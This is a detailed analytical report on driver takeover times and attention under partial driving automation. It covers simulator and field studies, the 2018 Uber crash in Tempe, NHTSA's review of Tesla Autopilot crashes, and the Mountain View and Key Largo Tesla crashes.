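The reasoning draws on predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues applied to driving in *Great expectations* (2017). According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. A driver who predicts that the car will brake sees little error at first, and so has little reason to intervene.

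### Two explanations for late braking

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this idea against a rival explanation, that supervising a machine makes people less alert. In a moving-base simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h with a gap of 2.5 seconds. In the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which held the speed constant, so they had to brake themselves whenever the van slowed. In the second they used adaptive cruise control, which failed without alerting them two of the six times the van braked.

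Both of their models assume that evidence builds up in the driver's mind until it reaches a threshold, set at 1, and the driver brakes. If *A* is the evidence so far, it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kε* − *m* + noise.

Here *ε* is the amount of looming beyond what the driver expects, *k* is how strongly the driver responds to it (the gain), and *m* is all other evidence for or against braking. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured looming as the image's rate of growth divided by its current size, which is roughly 1 divided by the time to collision.

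The looming prediction model uses the same gain, *k*, for ordinary and adaptive cruise control, and subtracts the looming expected from a working system. The lower gain model subtracts nothing and uses a smaller *k* for adaptive cruise control. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted the models to the data and estimated *k* at 4.8 for ordinary cruise control and, under the lower gain model, 1.6 for adaptive cruise control.

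A lower gain and an expectation of looming can produce similar delays. If the time to collision is held at 4 seconds, looming is 0.25 per second. With *m* at its fitted value of 0.025 and noise ignored, a driver using ordinary cruise control reaches the threshold in about 0.9 seconds. This rises to 2.7 seconds with the lower gain, and to 2.2 seconds with the original gain and an expected looming of 0.15 per second.

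The results favour the lower gain model but don't settle the matter. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters, the lower gain model scored 260.4 and the looming prediction model 266.4. Lower scores are better, and a gap of six is usually taken to mean that the lower-scoring model is about 20 times better supported. The lower gain model also came closer to reproducing how much drivers' braking times varied.

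Other results favoured the expectation explanation. The looming prediction model got the average braking times about right using only parameters fitted to the ordinary cruise control drive, whereas the researchers had to refit the gain for the lower gain model. The lower gain model also implies that the delay should shrink clearly when the van brakes harder, but the decrease in the data was not significant. When asked what had first alerted them, 27 of the 49 drivers said the system hadn't handled the situation as they expected.

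Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues say their looming prediction model may have been at a disadvantage because it assumes that every driver knows exactly how the system brakes. Real drivers' guesses must differ, which would spread out their braking times and might explain the poorer fit. They also doubt that 25 minutes of driving was long enough to reduce anyone's alertness. Their two models are compatible, and a bored driver who also trusts the car would have both delays.

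Reduced alertness does not easily explain the worst of the Volvo crashes, though. With the fitted lower gain, a driver who suddenly sees an obstacle 3 seconds away would respond with about 1.6 seconds left. This calculation applies a model of braking behind a van well beyond its original use, but it predicts a late response, whereas nearly half of the Volvo drivers who crashed never began to steer. A driver who expects the car to swerve at the last moment has no reason to act until that moment has passed.

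### Hazards in town, by day and by night

Researchers at the University of Leeds have since compared seeing a hazard with acting on it, in drivers who knew the car would not help them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator, on a simulated urban road with a 30 mph limit. Each driver made four drives, one for each combination of manual or hands-off Level 2 driving and daylight or darkness. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at each hazard.

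Automation did not significantly change how soon drivers looked at the three hazards that required them to act, but it delayed their response. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering input, relative to the moment the hazard became real, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road.

| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising, hands off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
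| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph a car covers 13 metres in a second. Drivers in manual control also took more precautions than supervising drivers, reacting more often to pedestrians who walked up to the kerb and then stopped.

This supports the main finding from the Volvo track, that automation can delay drivers' actions without impairing their ability to see a hazard. But expecting the car to brake doesn't easily explain the delay here, because Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. Perhaps some expected it to brake anyway, like the Volvo drivers who crashed after a classroom lesson on the car's limits.

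Expecting the car to act is only one of several possible causes of a delay of about a second. Supervising drivers had their hands and feet away from the controls and needed time to reach them. A manual driver can easily slow down slightly for a pedestrian who might step out, but a supervising driver has to switch the automation off to do so, and Lee and colleagues had asked participants to keep it on as much as possible. Lee and colleagues also counted any steering input above 2 degrees as a reaction, so some of the early "reactions" in manual driving may have been ordinary steering.

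Darkness had a smaller effect than automation. Drivers looked at pedestrians coming from the left about half a second later at night, but the difference was statistically significant only for the pedestrian who stopped at the kerb. Darkness did not significantly delay braking or steering for any of the three real hazards, and it did not add to the delay from automation. Wang and colleagues, however, found that drivers were far less likely to take over at all at night. The Leeds road had streetlights and a low speed limit, so the result gives little reassurance about drivers approaching an unlit stopped car at 70 mph.

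### What a test track cannot show

The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often drivers crash when their automation misses an obstacle. With a sample of 76, the true rate even for Volvo employees on this track could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Many cars on the road would also sound a collision warning or brake automatically, and the test car did neither.

Being in an experiment may also have influenced some drivers. A few of those who hit the rubbish bag in the second experiment said that the test was controlled and a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. On a real road, hitting a bag of rubbish may be better than swerving when there is oncoming traffic. But drivers in the third experiment hit the inflatable car just as often as the bag, and few people would choose to drive into the back of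 a car on a public road. Researchers can't ethically expose drivers to real danger, so they can't find out how many of those who didn't intervene would have done so if their lives had been at risk.

The half hour of nearly faultless driving could also have left the Volvo drivers more or less trusting than people who own such cars. Production systems wander, brake for no reason and switch themselves off, and an owner who sees this every week may stay more suspicious than the Volvo drivers were. But an owner whose car has handled the same commute for a year without trouble has had far more than 30 minutes to stop expecting failures.

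Pipkorn argues in her thesis that test tracks still have advantages over simulators, because drivers feel real motion, see a real road and probably take fewer risks. In her test-track experiments, she found none of the severe delays after a takeover request that simulator studies had reported. She attributes this partly to the realism and partly to the timing of the request. Her drivers received it before the obstacle appeared, while in most simulator studies it came as the obstacle appeared. The Volvo drivers who crashed were also on a test track, but they received no takeover request.

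## Takeovers on public roads: test drivers, car owners and the Tempe crash of 2018

Researchers staged all the failures described so far. On public roads, people take over from automation every day, usually without incident. Professional test drivers appear to do it in less than half the time that volunteers need in experiments, but most takeovers on public roads are easy. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the person at the wheel had a few seconds and no warning.

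### Test drivers in California

California makes companies that test self-driving cars on its roads report every disengagement. The state defines this as a driver switching the automation off because the system has failed or because safe driving requires it, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that the early reports also had to state how long the driver took to resume control.

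Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed these times for 1,143 takeovers in tests at four companies between 2014 and 2017. Company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. From those figures, Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds across the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. At 70 mph, a car travels about 50 metres in the 1.58 seconds between those two averages.

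The overall average of 1.14 seconds mostly reflects the quicker companies. A simple average of four company means with that range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the overall figure must be weighted toward companies that reported more takeovers. The company with the 3.10-second mean can have contributed at most about 14% of the takeovers.

It's also unclear what the companies were timing. When a driver switches the automation off because a cyclist is wobbling ahead, no alert marks when to start timing, and only the driver knows when the cyclist first looked worrying. Some of the very short times may therefore be little more than the time it took to move a hand.

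The companies supplied the figures themselves, and a short reaction time doesn't show that the driver then controlled the car well. Drivers are also poor judges of how well they took over. In a simulator study of 40 people, 69% of takeovers included an unintended lane departure, yet all but one driver called the takeover successful (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). Comparing companies by their drivers' reaction times is no safer than comparing them by disengagement counts. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo and Cruise had both dismissed those counts as a measure of how capable their cars are, and that a spokesman for California's motor vehicle department said the reports weren't meant for comparing companies.

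Still, the test drivers' speed is probably real to some extent. They have training, they know the technology is unfinished, and watching it is their job. Uber told its operators to hover their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. A car owner driving home from work is unlikely to hold that position for an hour.

### Ordinary drivers in borrowed cars

The largest body of evidence here on ordinary drivers comes from a study for the US government. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten partly automated cars to 120 people for four weeks each and recorded their everyday driving. The cars included the Tesla Model S, Audi Q7 and Volvo XC90. Participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both automated steering and speed control active.

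Drivers did other things at the wheel, but Russell and colleagues found no link between these tasks and the use of automation. Drivers generally responded to the car's requests to intervene, none of which was associated with a crash or near-crash. In 118 cases the driver had no hands on the wheel when the request came. The whole study recorded five minor crashes, none with injuries or visible damage, and 66 near-crashes. Their rate was not statistically related to how much of the automation was active. A smaller study of longer drives gave similar results.

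That is good evidence against a large, immediate increase in everyday risk, but 70,384 miles is too short a distance to show much about serious crashes. When an event never happens in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile (at 95% confidence). So a study with no injury crashes in 70,384 automated miles can't rule out a rate of one about every 23,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about every two years.

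Even the near-crashes are few, so a moderate increase in risk would have been hard to detect. If the 71 crashes and near-crashes had been spread evenly across all the miles, about 23 would have happened during automated driving, and chance alone could easily have made that number 15 or 30.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, worked with MIT researchers to look more closely at how behaviour changes with experience. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 drivers around Boston who each borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, for four weeks. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The percentages in the table cover all driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads, with and without automation.

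| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | After first update | After both updates |
| Emphasis of the training | Limits of the system | Limits of the system | Benefits of the system |
| Time spent on tasks needing eyes and hands | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Time spent holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Time with both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
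| Distraction and hands-off driving with Pilot Assist | Rose in second fortnight | Rose in second fortnight | High throughout |

In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Hands-off driving was still rare, taking up only about 25 seconds of each hour even in group C, perhaps because the car prompted drivers to steer if they let go for too long.

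The study can't establish that upbeat training caused group C's distraction. The software had also changed, with steadier lane centring and more insistent warnings, and the researchers had altered the recruitment criteria. The group was also very small, with only nine people. If they all drove equally far, a single driver who held a phone two-thirds of the time would add 7 percentage points to the average.

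Reagan and colleagues found that drivers were more distracted when using automation, but Russell and colleagues, whose sample was four times larger, found no increase. Reagan and colleagues also cite several other field studies in which drivers using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car, so some increase in distraction seems likely, at least for some drivers and systems. The size of the increase is much less certain. Reagan and colleagues excluded video shot in poor light, so their figures are of little use for night driving.

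More distraction may not show up as more crashes in a study of this size. Suppose a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and its driver is looking away 10% of the time. The two would coincide about once every 100,000 miles, or once every 50,000 if the driver looked away 20% of the time. Over the 70,384 automated miles in Russell's study, the expected number of such events would rise from 0.7 to 1.4. The risk would have doubled, but the study would be too small to detect the difference.

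### Taking over before anything goes wrong

Owners often take over before the car has made a mistake. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also used Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as motorways. They said they switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, such as in bad weather, near roadworks or before a difficult turn. Some did so to calm a nervous passenger or to avoid annoying the driver behind.

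A keyword search of the transcripts found 138 matches for actual or expected failure and 75 for bad weather. These numbers reflect what people talked about, not how often they took over. Nordhoff recruited the interviewees through online communities, largely for Tesla enthusiasts, and 30% were engineers, so they were unusually keen. People who don't notice when the car is about to fail would also have had little to say about anticipating it.

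Still, anticipation probably prevents a great many emergencies. A driver at 70 mph who sees roadworks 300 metres ahead and takes over at once has almost 10 seconds before reaching them. The driver may steer or brake gently, or just hold the wheel. This takeover succeeds because the driver was watching, so it gives almost no evidence of how quickly the same driver would respond to a surprise.

### Tempe, second by second

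On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road four lanes wide at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually complete record of a silent failure.

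Uber had designed the car to do all the driving on its mapped route, but the operator had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. In practice, she had the same job as a driver using partial automation. The car was travelling at about 44 mph under streetlights on a dry road when its sensors first detected the pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Speed | System's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
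|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
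| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | | Operator steers left |
| 0.7 s after | 37 mph | | Operator brakes |

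Each time the system changed the object's label, it discarded the object's past positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It then predicted a path from the label alone. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber had not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly before impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

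The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid build-up of braking. The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real ones. But the car alerted her only after the delay, when it was about 4 metres from the pedestrian.

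When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, and stopping in that distance required steady braking at about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at 9.0 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking might just have been enough if the brakes had responded instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit in place the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. The system would not have braked even that much, because it was designed not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

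### How long an attentive operator would have had

The operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact, and looked up again with about 1 second left. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

An operator watching the road would have had a clear line of sight from the moment the sensors detected the pedestrian, 107 metres before impact. But the car was still leaving a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, when the car came out of the bend and the pedestrian was entering the next lane.

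At 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s, firm braking at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres. Measured from the end of the bend, that leaves 45 metres, or 2.3 seconds, to respond. Measured from the first detection, it leaves 78 metres, or 3.9 seconds. Roughly 60 to 70% of the total time was available for noticing the pedestrian and reaching the brake.

The NTSB gives a similar range of 2 to 4 seconds. Its detailed figures, 1.9 and 3.5 seconds, are shorter than the estimates above, even though it assumed harder braking. It seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time from the time available, although braking uses up only half that much.

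An operator who matched the 1.14-second average from the California tests would have stopped more than 20 metres short of the pedestrian, even starting from the end of the bend. One who took the 2.72 seconds typical of experiments would have hit the pedestrian at about 25 mph.

These estimates depend on how visible she was. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact. If an attentive person couldn't have seen her any sooner, the operator would have had about half a second to start firm braking. The NTSB's investigators visited the site at night and found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car spotted a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres, though he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive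 operator would probably have had time seems sound, but the upper end of its range is optimistic for someone who wasn't expecting a pedestrian there.

The time available for a takeover had run out before the operator looked up. She began steering roughly a second after looking up, about as fast as the average test driver in California. The alert sounded only 0.18 seconds before she steered, too late to have prompted her.

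Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had disabled them whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have left the operator only about a second to start firm braking, so the automatic brakes would probably have mattered more. They would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the pedestrian's movements. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

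### Why a clean record says little about emergencies

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator successfully took control 3 seconds after the car sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging. She noted the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on. Records of takeovers mostly contain failures that drivers noticed, and this one would be an ordinary entry. The crash would be hard to include in a table of takeover times because she began to steer only at the moment of impact.

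Most of those failures also leave plenty of time. If one takeover in a thousand were as urgent as the one in Tempe, a collection of 1,143 would contain about one, and it would hardly affect the average even if it ended in a crash. In an emergency, even a quick takeover may avoid one crash but cause another. Earlier in Uber's testing, an operator had taken control to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one.

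The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, a pattern known as automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator in the crash had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person who used to sit beside the driver. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

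Video of the operator would have been a much better guide to the risk than her takeovers. On the night of the crash, she was looking at the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the pedestrian later crossed. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at the company had reviewed her footage before the crash. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

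## Tesla Autopilot crashes: how long the hazard was visible and what drivers did

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show what ordinary owners, unlike the paid operator in Tempe, do when partial automation misses a hazard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 of these crashes before it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. Where NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible, an attentive driver would usually have had five seconds or more to see it before the crash.

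### From 956 crashes to 109

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. The crash analysis in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers two groups of crashes. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied video, event data recorders and the cars' logs in depth. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

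They then set aside 489 of the 956. In 165 of these, another vehicle was at fault. In 131 the investigators couldn't reach a conclusion, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. The rest were 75 crashes involving a beta version of Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA counted separately, and 37 miscellaneous ones. That left 467 crashes in three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path
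- 145 in which the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road
- 111 in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident

Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, but the cruise control keeps the car moving. A driver who does this by accident has taken over the steering without knowing it. Of the 55 crashes in the detailed analysis that followed an accidental switch-off, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

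The detailed analysis included 143 frontal crashes, which are the ones that bear on reaction time. For 109 of them, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at a steady 70 mph towards a stationary object. They are only a guide, because NHTSA did not publish the speeds.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 70 mph |
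|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% | 156 to 313 m |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% | 63 to 156 m |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% | Less than 63 m |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 4.9 seconds, the time an average driver needs to stop from 70 mph. Another 42 crashes are harder to judge. A driver who was already watching the road and had 4 seconds could have stopped from that speed by reacting within 1.8 seconds, but nobody could have stopped in 2 seconds. In the remaining eight, braking could at best have made the crash less severe.

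These times are an upper limit on the time budget, because drivers can see an obstacle long before they have reason to act. A stopped car 10 seconds ahead hardly grows in the driver's view, and expectation mismatch may lead drivers to wait even longer, as it seems to have done on the Volvo track. Even so, a driver who became concerned only 5 seconds before impact would have had almost 3 seconds to reach the brake.

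### Late, or not at all

NHTSA had enough data on 135 crashes to determine how the driver responded. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. Together, these figures mean that in at least 60% of the crashes, the driver had neither braked nor steered by one second before impact.

A driver travelling at 70 mph who starts braking firmly one second away from a stopped vehicle still hits it at about 52 mph. The crash figures count drivers who reacted late together with drivers who never reacted, so they don't show how many had just looked up.

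The best data on when the car gave up control come from a smaller set, in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). It covers sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The separate forward collision warning did activate in most of the sixteen, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. A driver relying on the car to announce that it couldn't cope would have found out with less than 31 metres to go at 70 mph. (This average is sometimes easy to mistake for a finding about all 956 crashes, which it isn't.)

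In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Yet all eleven cars had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, and four of the drivers had received no reminder to pay attention during their last stretch on Autopilot. In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second.

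These crashes are consistent with the Volvo result on holding the wheel, though we can't tell from them how many other crashes the hands-on rule prevented. Tesla's check measured whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, which a person can do while reading a message. A camera that tracks the eyes, like the one in Ford's BlueCruise, comes closer to measuring attention.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. It also found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. Autopilot's response to small corrections can discourage drivers from staying involved.

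In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot covered by the US investigation, about two million, to improve the warnings. NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another the same day to examine whether the remedy worked.

### The hazards that drivers avoided

The investigators started from crashes, so their sample excludes every hazard that a driver noticed and avoided, as well as the early takeovers that Nordhoff's interviewees described. These percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a Tesla owner will miss a hazard that has been visible for five seconds.

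The table counts only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers avoided hazards that Autopilot missed. Suppose drivers failed to avoid 1% of the missed hazards that were visible for at least five seconds, and 10% of those visible for less. The 59 and 50 crashes in the table would then have come from 5,900 and 500 hazards. If drivers failed to avoid only 0.1% of the hazards in the first group, the same 59 crashes would have come from 59,000 hazards, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

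The sample was also bound to contain many inattentive drivers, because people who are watching the road usually avoid an obstacle that has been in view for ten seconds. The remaining crashes mostly involve drivers who weren't watching, or who were watching but waited to act. The data are therefore good evidence that a shortage of time did not cause most of these crashes, but they can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot users stop paying attention.

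Gaps in reporting distort the sample further. Tesla learns about crashes mainly when an airbag or seat-belt pretensioner fires, and even then only if the car has a mobile signal and an intact antenna. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If a driver looked up late, braked hard and hit the car in front at 10 mph, the crash may be missing from the data. So among all drivers who hit something on Autopilot, the share who braked in good time could well be higher than the 18% in this sample.

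### Mountain View: 5.9 seconds from drift to barrier

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The 38-year-old driver died. The barrier stood at the wide end of a gore, the paved triangle between a motorway lane and an exit lane. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), except for the speed at 5.9 seconds and the row at 2.1 seconds, which are calculated from its data.

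| Time before impact | Distance to barrier | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | 64 to 66 mph | The Tesla follows another car, about 25 m behind it |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | About 63 mph | Autosteer begins to steer left, towards the gore; the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 61.9 mph | The Tesla is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and speeds up towards its set speed of 75 mph |
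| 2.1 s | 63 m | About 66 mph | Last moment at which firm braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car |
| 0 s | 0 m | 70.8 mph | Impact, with no braking or steering by the driver |

The car did not alert the driver or brake automatically, because Tesla had designed the collision systems to recognise vehicles, not barriers. The car sped up in the gore, so it hit the barrier with about 31% more energy than it would have had at 61.9 mph.

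The driver had about 3.8 seconds from the start of the drift to reach the brake. Someone who took the average 2.72 seconds would have stopped with more than 30 metres to spare. But if the same person had not noticed the drift until the car was fully inside the gore, they would have hit the barrier at more than 45 mph. The outcome depended on noticing the first two seconds of drift, and the steering wheel had moved by only 5.6 degrees.

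The NTSB found in the car's logs that Autosteer had also turned left on two of this driver's earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within 2 seconds. The logs held no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the place from his routine, but he had texted a friend on 19 March that Autopilot had nearly driven him into the median there again. If he had corrected as quickly on the day of the crash, he would have steered back about 3.9 seconds before reaching the barrier.

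So he knew about the fault and where it happened, and he had corrected it before. But on the day of the crash, a strategy game was the frontmost application on his phone. The NTSB thought the game had probably distracted him, though the logs don't show whether he was holding the phone.

According to Tesla's statement in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view of the barrier. That agrees with the logs and would have left him about 3 seconds to start braking. However, the barrier was not a danger until the car turned towards it, so he needed to notice the car drifting.

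Tesla also pointed to the warnings the driver had received. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) cites the NTSB's preliminary findings that he received two visual alerts and one sound alert, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. His hands had been on the wheel three times in the last minute. On a divided highway behind another car, Autopilot waited 3 minutes without detecting pressure on the wheel before it gave a first visual alert, so six seconds without hands on the wheel was far too short to trigger a warning. At 70 mph, a car covers 5.6 kilometres in 3 minutes.

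The NTSB attributed the crash to the system steering the car into the gore and to the driver not responding because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Another car had wrecked the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

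### Key Largo: eleven seconds of clear road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, that ends at a T-junction. He had switched on Autopilot. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

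The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives the facts that the two sides did not materially dispute. The distances below and the 2.0-second row are calculated for a steady 62 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 66 s | | A visual alert tells McGee that cruise control will not brake while he presses the accelerator |
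| 11 s or more | 305 m or more | The junction is in clear view |
| 2.0 s | 55 m | Last moment at which firm braking would stop the car |
| 1.65 s | 46 m | Autopilot aborts and shows a visual alert |
| 0 s | 0 m | The car hits the Tahoe, without having braked |

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. A driver looking ahead would have had about 9 seconds to reach the brake, more than three times the average takeover time in experiments. McGee was looking at the floor, so his reaction speed hardly matters.

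The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning. It showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, which was no use to a driver who was bending down and too late for any driver to avoid the crash. If the driver had braked firmly the instant the alert appeared, the car would still have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. With a reaction time of 1.14 seconds, the average for Californian test drivers, it would have hit at more than 50 mph.

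In three months of ownership, the driver had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he kept ignoring its warnings. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and use Autopilot again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have brought another. He knew he was responsible for stopping at stop signs. He also testified that he thought the car would not hit a parked vehicle, which may have made reaching for the phone seem less risky.

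### Who was to blame?

The family of Benavides Leon and Angulo sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a jury found the company partly liable, assigning 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

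In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said McGee was "reckless in the extreme by ignoring or overriding every safety feature in his car". It argued that it had warned him clearly and repeatedly, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts had faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on that type of road, for monitoring drivers' hands instead of their eyes, and for emergency braking that ignored objects outside the car's lane. Tesla replied that its design met or exceeded the industry standards of the time.

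Tesla's argument is strongest on braking. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot. The argument is weaker on monitoring, because the car let him use Autosteer on Card Sound Road even though the owner's manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads. Tesla also had a record of 23 strikeouts and did little about them.

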